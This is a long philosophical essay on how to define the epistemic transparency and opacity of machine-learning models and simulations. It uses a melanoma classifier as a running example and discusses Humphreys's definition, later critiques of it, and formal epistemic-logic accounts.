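# How to define the epistemic transparency of AI systems and other opaque models

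## What epistemic transparency is, and two ways to define it

A model is epistemically transparent when a person can know and understand what matters about how it works and what it represents. Otherwise, it is epistemically opaque. Philosophers of science began studying the subject in the 2000s, when Paul Humphreys argued that scientists who run large computer simulations often cannot follow the steps between a model's inputs and its results. Machine learning, in which software sets most of a model's details from data, has since made the problem more common and probably harder.

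The wording above is only a starting point, since "a person", "understand" and "what matters" all still need to be defined. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* found that the literature does not agree on a definition of epistemic opacity in AI. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML ‘How We Define’*, a glossary for people who document machine-learning systems, also notes that the meaning of AI transparency varies between publications.

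### A classifier with nothing hidden

Suppose a research group trains a neural network to classify photographs of skin lesions. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. This one takes an image and estimates the probability that the lesion is a melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. The group publishes the code, the weights, and every training image with its diagnosis.

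Real classifiers come close to this. Ilyosbekov (2025), in *MelanomaNet*, published the code for one and used a public collection of 25,331 images. *Dermatology AI audit* (2023), an open deposit by researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford, contains the weights of a retrained version of the classifier that won a 2020 melanoma competition. Doctors also have reason to be interested. HealthDay reported on a June 2026 study that compared AI models with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases. According to ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026), a recent model beat physicians with less than three years' experience and matched those with three to ten, but dermatologists with more than ten years' experience outperformed every model.

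Four people download the group's files. The developer who wrote the training code can recompute any output but may still not know why the network does badly on photographs from a new clinic. The dermatologist wants to know whether the score depends on features a colleague would consider, such as irregular pigment, or on something incidental, such as a surgeon's ink. The patient wants to know why their mole got a high score, and perhaps whether it would have got the same score on lighter skin. The tumour biologist cares little about any single diagnosis. If the network separates melanomas from harmless moles by a texture that dermatologists have never described, the biologist wants to know whether that texture reflects how the tumours grow or only how clinics photograph them.

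None of them can find the answer by reading the files. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) shows how much work it takes to get such answers from a classifier's weights. The team audited five dermatology classifiers. For each one, they trained a second network to alter photographs just enough to push the classifier's output towards "benign" or "malignant". Two dermatologists, who didn't know which image was which, then compared the altered pairs and recorded the differences.

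The dermatologists most often recorded darker pigment in the lesion, as a dermatologist would hope. But the outputs also shifted with the colour and texture of the surrounding skin and the tint of the photograph. When the team varied the tint of 20,260 images, a pinker tint shifted one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant. The dermatologists could record only differences they noticed and could describe, so the audit may have missed patterns specific to the networks.

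The worry about ink also has a basis. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite an earlier test in which surgical skin markings cut a certified network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly classifies as harmless, from 84.1% to 45.8%. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in general-purpose models that take both images and text. Their predictions of malignancy depended partly on the blue and purple marks that dermatologists draw on lesions due for biopsy.

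An explanation of a classifier can be wrong, and Rahman and colleagues tested how often. They trained 16 control classifiers, each to detect one known feature of a lesion, and checked whether explanation methods found that feature. An established method, which looks for directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to named concepts, found it in 11 of the 16. Their own method, which generates images with more or less of a feature and records how the classifier's score moves, found it in all 16. In real melanoma classifiers, however, changes in seven clinical features and in colour accounted for only 10% to 29% of the variance in how the scores moved. Most of the classifiers' behaviour therefore remained unexplained in a dermatologist's terms, even though the researchers had the weights, the data and a method that had passed the control tests.

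### Disclosure and the demand for openness

Much of the public discussion of AI transparency concerns disclosure, the opposite of secrecy. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, report that transparency is the most common principle across 84 sets of ethics guidelines for AI. They trace some of the word's appeal to a metaphor that treats knowing as seeing, so that people will know once whatever blocks their view is removed. Nothing about the lesion classifier is kept secret, but the dermatologist still does not know about the ink.

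*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) counts the release of weights and architecture as one part of transparency, and cites a Stanford index that scores the developers of large AI models on 100 indicators. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, which matters to anyone who wants to check these models from outside. But such an index mainly records what companies publish, so the lesion group could score near the top without anybody understanding the classifier any better.

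In practice, outsiders usually need disclosure before they can understand a system. DeGrave and colleagues had to leave several well-known classifiers out of their audit because the makers declined to share the full models. But disclosure does not guarantee epistemic transparency, and the people who built a system can sometimes have epistemic transparency without disclosing anything. For example, a clinic may fully understand its five-question scoring sheet while keeping it secret.

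Ethical and political demands for openness are different again, because they concern what people owe one another. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes the usual case that disclosure in automated decision-making promotes accountability, exposes bias and lets people challenge the basis of a wrong decision. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, accept that case but find that many proposals ask for disclosures that would not achieve the proposals' own goals. Identifying this gap requires a view of what people would have to know for a proposal to meet its goals, which is an epistemic question. Greif, in *The Meanings of Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, separates technical requirements, ethical and political demands, and epistemic norms, and argues more generally that meeting the requirements and demands depends on spelling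 out the norms. For example, if a law gives the patient a right to an explanation, somebody still has to work out what would count as one.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and cases in which people lack the training to understand the information they receive, and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable makers and users of a system. This restriction excludes the patient's difficulty, and perhaps the dermatologist's. Other philosophers do count it as opacity, so part of the dispute is about whose understanding matters.

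### Model, target and training

Greif follows the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, who held that a scientific model describes and interprets a phenomenon in a way that makes it easier to access. A model's target is whatever in the world people use the model to represent, predict or explain. For the dermatologist, the lesion classifier's target is the link between how a lesion looks and whether it is malignant. The tumour biologist will more likely see the disease itself as the target, and will judge the same model by a stricter standard.

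Machine learning adds a distinction between the learning algorithm and the trained model, which the word "algorithm" tends to blur. The learning algorithm sets the network's weights by comparing its outputs with the known diagnoses, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many times. In symbols, the learning algorithm *A* takes the training data *D* and returns a long list of weights, θ = *A*(*D*). The trained model is the resulting function *f*<sub>θ</sub>, which turns an image *x* into a score *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*).

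A student can learn how *A* works in an afternoon, and anyone can browse *D*, but neither gives much insight into *f*<sub>θ</sub>. Creel points out that computer scientists want both the learning process and its product to be transparent, so "the algorithm is transparent" may be true of *A* and false of *f*<sub>θ</sub>.

The training data can suggest explanations to test. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the audit of five classifiers, guesses that a classifier might link hair with melanoma because many of the confirmed melanomas in its training set happened to lie on hairy skin. One could count the hairy photographs in *D* to see whether this is plausible, but one would have to test *f*<sub>θ</sub> to find out whether hair changes the score. One would have to study patients to find out whether hair has anything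 to do with melanoma, because that question concerns the target.

### What a definition can be

People who ask for a definition of epistemic transparency may want different things. The most demanding is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for a model to be transparent to a person. Humphreys's definition of opacity has this form. A single counterexample can refute such a definition. Suppose a philosopher proposes that a model is transparent to exactly those people who can work out its outputs step by step. The lesion classifier is a counterexample, because its developer can do that, given enough time, and still learn nothing about the ink.

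Rudolf Carnap, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, had a more relaxed aim, which he called explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve the intended uses, fruitful for further inquiry and, other things being equal, simple. Fruitfulness can outweigh similarity. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. Scientists similarly moved from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to temperature in degrees.

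An explication can be more or less useful but not simply correct, and one word can have several explications for different purposes. That would suit a word like "transparency". The standing objection, from Peter Strawson, is that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject. For example, if a dermatologist asks whether anybody understands a classifier and a philosopher explicates "transparent" as "having few weights", the dermatologist can fairly object that this doesn't answer the question.

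A definition can also be a measurement procedure, which *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* (Swartz, 1997) calls an operational definition. For the lesion classifier, researchers might let a dermatologist study 50 images with their scores and then predict the classifier's verdicts on 50 new ones. The share of correct predictions would be the classifier's transparency to that dermatologist. Researchers like such a number because it allows comparisons. But the dermatologist might predict the verdicts well merely because both the dermatologist and the classifier usually get the diagnosis right, in which case the test measures their shared accuracy and has little to do with understanding.

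Lastly, a definition can record how people use a word, as a dictionary does. An accurate record for "transparency" would include disclosure, because many policy documents use the word that way. Such a definition could be wrong about how people use the word, but not about classifiers, because it only describes usage. A practice-based definition starts from the same sort of evidence but also considers how a research community builds and tests its models.

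### Two questions in one

In a trivial sense, anyone can define epistemic transparency a priori, that is, without relying on observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that stipulating a meaning yields truths that are certain and a priori. If we stipulate that "transparent" means "having fewer than ten weights", we know without observation that a model with nine weights is transparent. But this doesn't tell us what the dermatologist lacks. Whether transparency can be defined a priori is an interesting question only for definitions that must fit something beyond what someone stipulates, and for those it divides into two questions.

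The question of method is whether philosophers can reach a good definition by reflecting on knowledge, understanding and models, or must study how researchers build and use models. The question of scope is whether a single, universal definition can hold for every system, user and purpose. People who doubt that transparency has an a priori definition sometimes doubt that reflection is enough and sometimes doubt that a universal definition exists, and the two questions can have different answers.

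For example, chemists had to investigate water to discover that it is H<sub>2</sub>O, and reflecting on the word "water" would not have revealed this. Yet on the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, "water is H<sub>2</sub>O" is true of all actual and possible water. Similarly, someone might observe dermatologists, physicists and engineers working with neural networks, find out what all of them need in order to understand one, and arrive at a definition that holds everywhere.

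The reverse can also happen. Without doing any fieldwork, a philosopher can argue that what matters about a model depends on what one wants it for, and that people want models for different things, so no single list of conditions can serve as a universal definition.

If a survey finds five research communities using "transparent" in five ways, that is a reason to study practice before proposing a definition, but it does not rule out a common core that none of the five has yet put into words. An intermediate case is the schema, a definition with blanks, such as "transparent to user A for purpose P". The blanks are filled in differently for each user and purpose, but the form stays the same. Whether that makes the schema universal depends on how informative the fixed part is when the blanks are empty.

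Humphreys defined opacity by what a given person does not know about a process, and later philosophers have tried to repair the definition where it seemed too strict or too vague. Others have looked for formal conditions meant to hold for any system. Creel divides transparency into three forms, which concern the algorithm, the code that implements it, and the running of that code on particular hardware and data. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Zednik makes transparency depend on who is asking, since for many people the learned weights are the wrong thing to know about. Greif ties transparency to what a model is for and how its users relate it to its target, so the definition depends heavily on modelling practice. AI researchers and the scientists who use machine learning have set their own working criteria. Durán doubts that trust in an algorithm has to rest on transparency, and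 looks outside the algorithm for what justifies that trust.

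## Humphreys's definition and the attempts to repair it

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing reflected on what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, and arrived at a definition of computation that still holds for every computer in use. Philosophers who want a universal definition of epistemic transparency hope that reflection can produce one too. The best-known attempt comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia who died in 2022.

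Humphreys's book *Extending Ourselves* (2004) defines a process as transparent to people who can break what happens between a model's inputs and outputs into modular steps, each "methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with others" (quoted in Creel). *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines opacity instead. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time *t* if and only if X does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process" at *t*. The process is essentially opaque to X exactly when X's own nature rules out knowing all of those elements.

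Let *R*(*P*) be the set of epistemically relevant elements of a process *P*. *P* is opaque to X at *t* if X does not know at least one element of *R*(*P*) at *t*. *P* is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all the elements of *R*(*P*) together, even if X could know any one of them on its own.

Something can be transparent by one formulation and opaque by the other, although Creel treats the two as equivalent. Suppose a clinic scores moles with a five-question sheet, and one question adds two points if the patient's surname begins with a vowel. Anyone who has read the sheet knows all its steps, so it is transparent to them by the 2009 formulation. It fails the 2004 one because the surname step is not acceptable. The 2004 formulation also depends on what people are able to do, whereas the 2009 one depends on what they already know, so by the 2009 formulation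 even a sensible sheet is opaque to someone who hasn't read it.

The argument for a definition of this form is that X and *t* account for the differences between users while everything else stays fixed. An amount of dark chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a small dog, but toxicologists don't need a separate definition of "poisonous" for each species. Similarly, the lesion classifier can be transparent to its developer and opaque to the dermatologist under the same definition, so this difference is no evidence against a universal one. The definition also doesn't mention computers. Durán, in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, reproduces the opening of a later manuscript in which Humphreys agrees that it also covers other processes, such as the workings of scientific instruments. We can work out some of the definition's consequences without empirical research,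 such as that X can overcome ordinary opacity by learning, but not essential opacity.

### The definition applied to the lesion classifier

Humphreys defined opacity for processes, and held that code in a file is not a simulation until a machine runs it. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* concludes that equations and algorithms are not opaque in themselves. The lesion classifier involves at least two processes that could be opaque: the training run that produced the weights, and the run that turns one photograph into a score.

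The same process can also be opaque to one agent and transparent to another. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how human computers produced large mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each did a small part of the calculation without needing to understand the rest, but a leading mathematician could in principle check every step. The lesion group's developer and dermatologist differ in much the same way, at least with regard to the code.

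The time *t* is the date at which one assesses what X knows. If the developer learns about the ink from an audit in June, a process that was opaque in May might no longer be opaque. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) instead adds a deadline, describing opacity as an inability to survey the steps "in a timely manner". A classifier that a research team could work out over a year may be opaque in this sense to a dermatologist with ten minutes for each patient.

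The word "all" makes the definition strict. The process is as opaque to a developer who knows everything relevant except the effect of the ink as it is to someone who knows nothing about the process. Humphreys noted that readers could easily define partial opacity for themselves.

To see how the nature of X matters, suppose the classifier does four billion multiplications for each photograph, which is ordinary for such networks. A developer who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 127 years to check a single score. Each multiplication is easy, but nobody lives long enough to do them all. The run is therefore essentially opaque to every human being if the multiplications are epistemically relevant elements, which the definition leaves open.

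### Why simulation seemed to make opacity unavoidable

Humphreys was mainly concerned with computer simulations, which typically represent a system such as the atmosphere and calculate its state at each moment from its state a moment before. In his 2009 paper, he replied to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys listed four new problems, including opacity, which is arguably the most controversial, according to Durán and Formanek. He argued that before the 1940s, scientists could not automate the process of applying a theory in a way that put parts of that process completely out of human reach. Teams had already begun to divide their work so that no member understood all of it, but a simulation contains calculations that no person or group can reproduce in practice.

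The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Extending Ourselves* (2004) distinguishes two sources of opacity in the book. A computation may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm may link the inputs to the outputs. Either can occur without the other. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from one to a billion takes about a billion steps, too many for anyone to follow. Following them is unnecessary, because the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same answer in one line and a student can see why it works.

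In the Game of Life, by contrast, cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules about their neighbours. Humphreys mentions that people worked through the first versions by hand. But no general formula gives the state of the grid after a thousand rounds, so one has to work through them all. Humphreys described such processes with a phrase borrowed from the vision scientist David Marr, as ones whose interaction is "its own simplest description".

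A formula that gives the answer directly is an analytic solution, and San Pedro shows what difference one can make with a pendulum. If φ is the pendulum's angle, *L* its length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, then

d²φ/d*t*² + (*g*/*L*) sin φ = 0.

San Pedro treats this equation as one that a computer has to solve numerically, in many small steps. For small swings, however, sin φ is almost equal to φ, and replacing it with φ gives an equation with a simple solution, φ(*t*) = φ<sub>0</sub> cos(√(*g*/*L*) *t*), where φ<sub>0</sub> is the starting angle. San Pedro considers the derivation of this solution fully transparent and concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque. One could object that the simplified problem no longer needs a simulation. San Pedro replies that choosing and simplifying a model is part of simulating, and that producing a table of values from the formula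 is also a calculation.

Humphreys similarly held that if mathematicians found analytic solutions for today's intractable models, the opacity would disappear. The pendulum suggests that an analytic solution may not be enough. Mathematicians have had an exact solution for large swings since the nineteenth century, using elliptic functions, but few people would understand the motion much better after seeing it. The cosine formula helps because one can reason with it, for example to work out that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. With only a numerical simulation, one would have to run it again for each new length.

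The lesion classifier doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its training has no analytic solution, so the learning algorithm has to search for good weights step by step. But the trained model *f*<sub>θ</sub> is already an explicit formula, with no equation left to solve. The problem is that it contains millions of numbers and nobody has a shorter formula that does the same job.

Humphreys thought that opacity had an ordinary cause. In a passage of the 2004 book that Durán quotes, he called the need for speed "the root cause of all epistemic opacity in this area" and wrote that a computation slowed down enough for a person to examine each step would become transparent. Since people cannot get around that need, he concluded that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". In 2009 he called it a philosophical fantasy to claim that people could in principle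 work out any simulation without computers.

### Speed and the number of steps

Creel objects that speed "is not the operative concept". Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast for anyone to watch, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. The size and complexity of a program make checking it infeasible. Slowing it down would not help if going through the steps took longer than a lifetime.

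This seems right about what opacity is, but it doesn't count against the 2009 definition, which never mentions speed. Humphreys still uses speed to explain why scientists put up with opacity. Forecasters can't replace a fast process with one slow enough to follow, because a weather simulation that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting.

Creel's other objections to the idea of tracing steps are stronger. Programmers can always break a program into steps by tracing its execution, so decomposition alone is too easy to achieve. Someone who has traced a path may still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. A person who follows one path also learns little about the rest of the program. If people could follow only the path that immediately produces an error message, nobody would call the whole program transparent.

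There may be far too many possible paths to require people to follow every one. A program that makes 300 yes-or-no choices in a row can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> paths, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Symons and Horner (2014) argue in *Software Intensive Science* that this growth in the number of paths limits the standard techniques for correcting errors in software.

### What makes an element relevant

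Humphreys came closest to explaining relevance when he remarked that one person may regard a step in a mathematical proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it trivial enough to leave out. This makes relevance depend on the person, but a footnote on the same page ties it to the kind of process.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects to both answers. The kind of process cannot determine what is relevant, because people study the same process with different aims and so need to know different things. But if relevance depends on what X wants to know, no process is opaque to someone with no interest in it, because *R*(*P*) is then empty and X trivially knows everything in it. The lesion classifier, for example, would be fully transparent to a hospital manager who didn't care how it works.

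Beisbart also points out that dividing a computation into elements causes trouble whether the elements are large or small. The developer might divide the lesion classifier's run into four stages: resize the photograph, detect simple features, combine them and produce a score. Each stage seems relevant, but the developer can easily know something about all four, such as what each one passes to the next, so the run would count as transparent. If the elements are single multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Humphreys mentioned a long-standing dispute about whether the users of a scientific instrument need to know in detail how it works. Beisbart suggests that if they don't, many details of a simulation may be irrelevant too. Humphreys also thought that leaving out some details can improve understanding.

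The ink example poses a further difficulty. The dermatologist needs to know that ink raises the score, which is a regularity across many runs with different photographs, not a step, large or small, in a single run. One could still call this regularity an "element" of the process, but then the word would cover any fact about the classifier that somebody might need.

It is also unclear what knowing an element involves. Beisbart asks whether X has to know that the element exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. The developer could look up any weight in the published file, and might be said to know the weights in that limited sense, without knowing what any of them does.

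Durán and Formanek try to repair the definition by counting only the steps that justify the result. Beisbart grants that this avoids the problem with large and small elements, since nobody can check the whole justification by hand, however it is divided. But opacity then means only that nobody can check by hand whether a program solves its equations correctly. Simulation scientists have long known this and test their programs in other ways.

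A defender of Humphreys could fairly reply that relevance was always meant to vary. Whether someone is tall also depends on the comparison, yet "tall" has a definition. But this reply turns Humphreys's definition into a schema with blanks for the agent, the time and the relevant elements, and most of the content is in the last blank. Until we fill it, we learn only that a process is opaque to people who don't know everything that matters about it, which is close to the starting point that the definition was supposed to improve on.

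### Opacity that no agent could overcome

Humphreys explains essential opacity by the nature of the agent. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that this explanation doesn't always work, because the opacity of some simulations and machine-learning processes does not arise from an agent's limits and does not change when those limits do. Alvarado calls such cases agent-neutral or agent-independent, and concludes that the usual accounts miss some kinds and sources of opacity.

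The program with 2<sup>300</sup> paths might be a case of this kind. No human could follow every path, but neither could a computer the size of a planet, so it would be odd to explain this by the shortness of human life.

Humphreys's definition still classifies the case correctly. If the paths are all relevant and no finite agent can know them all, then the process is essentially opaque to every finite agent. So Alvarado's argument, if correct, shows that the definition doesn't explain every case it covers, which is a weaker objection than that it gets cases wrong. The source of the opacity still matters in practice, because better tools or an artificial investigator might overcome the limits of human memory or lifespan, and Humphreys did discuss a future in which machines carry out science without people. Overcoming an obstacle that lies in the process would require changing the process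 itself.

Beisbart mentions Newman's argument that good software construction can avoid opacity in simulations. If engineers build a program from separate modules, they can test each module without following every path through the whole program. But this works only if somebody designed the parts. Nobody designed the lesion classifier's weights, and nothing in the training process required them to form modules that people could test separately.

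### Knowing every step without understanding

In 2017 Humphreys moved away from counting steps. Beisbart reports that Alvarado and Humphreys called a representation opaque if its states, or the rules that lead from one state to the next, are not open to "scrutiny, analysis, interpretation, and understanding by humans". This definition fits the lesion classifier well, because its internal numbers don't obviously stand for anything a dermatologist could name. But Beisbart objects that it leaves out the Game of Life, whose outcomes are hard to understand even though its states and rules are very clear.

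Beisbart's main complaint about the 2009 definition is that it is too narrow. In his example, a super-scientist named Susan knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked them all, but may still not grasp how they are connected. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at some step and what the values were at the step before, but not that those values are the reason it rose. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. Susan has the knowledge that Humphreys asked for, but Beisbart argues that she lacks understanding.

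Humphreys quotes a similar remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a computer could track every molecule in a glass of water and produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. A defender of the definition might say that the connections between steps, and the larger patterns, are themselves epistemically relevant elements, so Susan doesn't know all the elements. That would rescue the definition, but only by making it depend even more on what counts as "relevant".

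Beisbart therefore starts again from the ordinary dictionary meaning of "opaque", which is hard to see through or hard to understand. Beisbart considers the objection that ordinary language is irrelevant to the study of simulations, and replies that Humphreys and others were in effect explicating a word that people already use, and that philosophers who give it a special meaning tend to slip back into the ordinary one.

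Under the replacement definition, a particular application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists in the default setting find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. The method as a whole is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are. In the default setting, the scientists have built the program, know its variables and assumptions, and have just run it for the first time.

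Opacity is then a disposition of the method to resist knowledge and understanding. This corrects an odd result of the 2009 definition, which counts the unread scoring sheet as opaque even though anyone who looks at it will easily understand it. It also allows for opacity that people can overcome with effort, which a definition that required knowledge or understanding to be impossible would exclude.

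Beisbart's example is HadCM3, a climate model from Britain's Met Office, which predicted that the global sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One could try to explain this prediction by the currents in the computer's hardware, by the calculations, or by the states of the modelled climate. The hardware and the calculations are too complicated for anyone to know in detail. But scientists can know the model's starting state and its equations, and they can usually make a good case that the program solves them accurately enough. So, according to Beisbart, it is not too difficult to know why the model gave 0.44 metres.

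Understanding is much harder. Beisbart follows the philosopher Alison Hills, for whom understanding why something is so includes being able to reason about slightly different cases. Climate scientists would need to work out, for example, how far the sea would rise if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to change for the rise to be 0.32 metres. They cannot do this in their heads, so Beisbart counts the simulation as opaque.

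They can, however, change the model and run it again. Beisbart replies that this is slow and expensive, citing a figure of about four hours on one processor to simulate one month of climate in a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, simulating the 110 years to 2100 would take more than seven months. Beisbart adds that scientists who do many such runs mostly learn whether an outcome will rise or fall, but often need to know by how much.

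The reply about computing resources fails for the lesion classifier, which produces a new score in a fraction of a second. DeGrave and colleagues could test the effect of tint on thousands of photographs, yet the classifier remained hard to understand because somebody first had to think of varying the tint. Rahman and colleagues also varied features at will, and most of their classifiers' behaviour remained unexplained. The lesion classifier also lacks the kind of explanation that makes the climate model's outcome relatively easy to know. Scientists wrote down HadCM3's equations for the ocean and the atmosphere before anyone ran the program, but nobody wrote down equations relating pigment to melanoma for the network to solve. If Beisbart's definition is right, this is a reason to think that such a classifier is more opaque than a climate simulation, though Beisbart leaves that comparison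 to future research.

### Whether "understanding" solves the problem of relevance

Beisbart addresses the problem of relevance. Whatever else people want from a simulation, they run it to find out what happens in the model, so the relevant knowledge and understanding concern why that outcome arose. This is an improvement. How finely one divides the computation no longer matters, because an explanation at any level will do. And the hospital manager's indifference no longer makes a model transparent, because the standard is what average scientists would find difficult.

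But some of the problem reappears in the term "understanding". Hills's test concerns cases similar to the actual one, and somebody has to decide which similar cases count. For the dermatologist, they include the same lesion without the ink. A developer looking for a fault may care about the same network with one layer removed, and the patient may want to know about the same mole on lighter skin. A person can do well on one set of cases and badly on another, and the word "understanding" doesn't specify which set is the right one.

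The phrase "average scientists" raises a similar question, since the lesion classifier's users include both dermatologists and engineers. Beisbart argues that the exact level of ability doesn't matter for simulations, because they are opaque at any reasonable level. That may be true of climate models, but a decision chart with forty branches could be clear to an engineer and baffling to a dermatologist. Beisbart allows for calling something simply "opaque", without saying how opaque, in which case the context sets the threshold.

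Beisbart could answer that every account of explanation has to deal with such choices, so they are no special defect in a definition of opacity. He also deliberately avoids committing to one theory of understanding. Even so, his definition can be both universal and definite only if the relevant "why" questions are the same everywhere, or if something else settles which ones to ask. It does have more content than Humphreys's definition with its blanks empty, because it specifies an ability to look for, that of explaining outcomes and, on Hills's account, reasoning about variations.

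The tumour biologist is harder for Beisbart's definition to accommodate. Beisbart sets aside the further goals that people pursue through a simulation, on the grounds that they vary too much for a general definition. Suppose the biologist learned exactly why the classifier gave each photograph its score, and could predict how every change to a photograph would alter the score. The classifier would then be transparent by Beisbart's definition, but the biologist might still not know whether the texture it relied on had anything to do with how melanomas grow.

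## Formal definitions meant to hold for every system

Humphreys left open which elements of a process are epistemically relevant and what it takes to know one. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, tried to settle both questions for algorithms. They took the relevant elements from a textbook description of an algorithm as a procedure that turns an input into an output. Every algorithm has these three elements, so the list no longer changes from case to case.

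Kubyshkina and Petrolo also replaced knowledge with justification. Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that such a belief can be true by luck. For example, someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't know the time. Kubyshkina and Petrolo concluded that a definition of opacity has to spell out what justifies the agent's belief.

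### Input, procedure and output

By their definition, an algorithm is epistemically opaque to an agent A at a time *t* if and only if, at *t*, A lacks an epistemic justification for at least one of the algorithm's input, procedure, and output. It is transparent to A only if A has all three justifications.

Their example is a neural network that recognises faces. A user may not know which images the developers trained it on, which makes the input opaque even if the user took the photograph being analysed. The user may not know what the network's inner layers do, perhaps because nobody has explained convolution (sliding a small filter across an image). Or the network may classify two photographs as showing different people when the user knows they show the same person.

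Because of its condition on outputs, this definition can count an algorithm as opaque to someone who understands it. Suppose a dermatologist reads the clinic's scoring sheet that adds two points for a surname beginning with a vowel. The dermatologist then knows exactly how the sheet works, and rejects its scores for that reason. By this definition the sheet is opaque to the dermatologist, although it would be more natural to call it transparent. Kubyshkina and Petrolo might accept this result, since they describe opacity as a problem about the reliability of algorithms as well as access to them. But "opaque" then covers both not understanding an algorithm and not trusting it, and these call for different remedies.

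It is unclear what the condition on procedures requires. Kubyshkina and Petrolo explain "evidence for a procedure" as understanding a particular way of producing an output from an input. The lesion classifier's developer has the training images, knows what each layer calculates and usually accepts the scores. If that is enough, the classifier is transparent to a developer who does not know about the ink. One could insist that the developer lacks the required understanding until they learn about the ink, but then "understanding" is as vague as "relevant" was in Humphreys's definition.

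Kubyshkina and Petrolo also translated their definition into epistemic logic, which represents an agent's knowledge with a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be for all the agent can tell. The agent knows the input *a*, written *Ka*, if *a* is present in every one of these worlds. The agent has evidence for the procedure α, written □α, if at least one piece of evidence covers only worlds that contain α. And the agent believes the output *p*, written *Bp*, if *p* is true in every world that remains when the agent combines as much of the evidence as is consistent. An algorithm with these three components is opaque to the agent exactly when

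¬*Ka* ∨ ¬□α ∨ ¬*Bp*,

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

In one of their models, the output is true in all four worlds, and one piece of evidence covers three worlds that all contain the procedure, but the input is missing from one world. So only the input makes the algorithm opaque. A patient could be in this position if they accept the score and know roughly how the network works, but can't tell whether the training images included skin like theirs.

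A year later, in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023) admitted two limits of this logic. Its representation of the justifications for input and output was too idealised, and it didn't represent an algorithm's inner structure, so the relation between input, procedure and output remained implicit. Their new version covers classifiers that check each item for a list of features. In their example, a dog detector is given a photograph of a cat and checks the shape of the head, the shape of the nose and the length of the whiskers. The head matches the pattern for dogs, but the nose and whiskers don't.

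The detector is transparent to this person if three conditions hold. First, the person considers it possible that the photograph matches the features in the way it actually does. Second, for every possible input, they have evidence of a process that leads from the features to a verdict. Third, they don't disbelieve the verdict on the cat. This definition treats the training images as part of the procedure, whereas under the 2022 definition, not knowing them made the input opaque.

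The conditions on input and output are also weaker than before, because the person no longer has to know the input or believe the output. On the usual reading of possible worlds, people who know nothing about a classifier rule nothing out, so they pass both conditions automatically. Petrolo and colleagues avoid this in one example by treating a person who is unaware of a feature as someone who rules out the match, but the definition doesn't require modeling ignorance this way. The formula for opacity also mistakenly requires something to go wrong for every photograph in the input, although one failure is enough under the definitions of justification. The formula and the definitions agree in the example only because it has a single photograph.

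For the lesion classifier, the bigger difficulty is listing the features. A person can write down "shape of the nose", but a trained network comes with weights, and nobody has a list of what it checks. Petrolo and colleagues leave open whether their definition covers every form of opacity, and plan to compare their logic with others. One of these is from Liu and Lorini's *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022), which interprets a black box as uncertainty about which classifier in a set is the actual one. On that reading, a classifier would arguably no longer be a black box once its weights were published, because they determine which function it computes.

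### Agreement between a model and its user

A different approach is to ignore the steps and ask whether a person can predict what the model will do. This idea is common in AI research, where the usual term is interpretability. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* defines the term informally in two ways, as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. It describes the concept as difficult to define mathematically.

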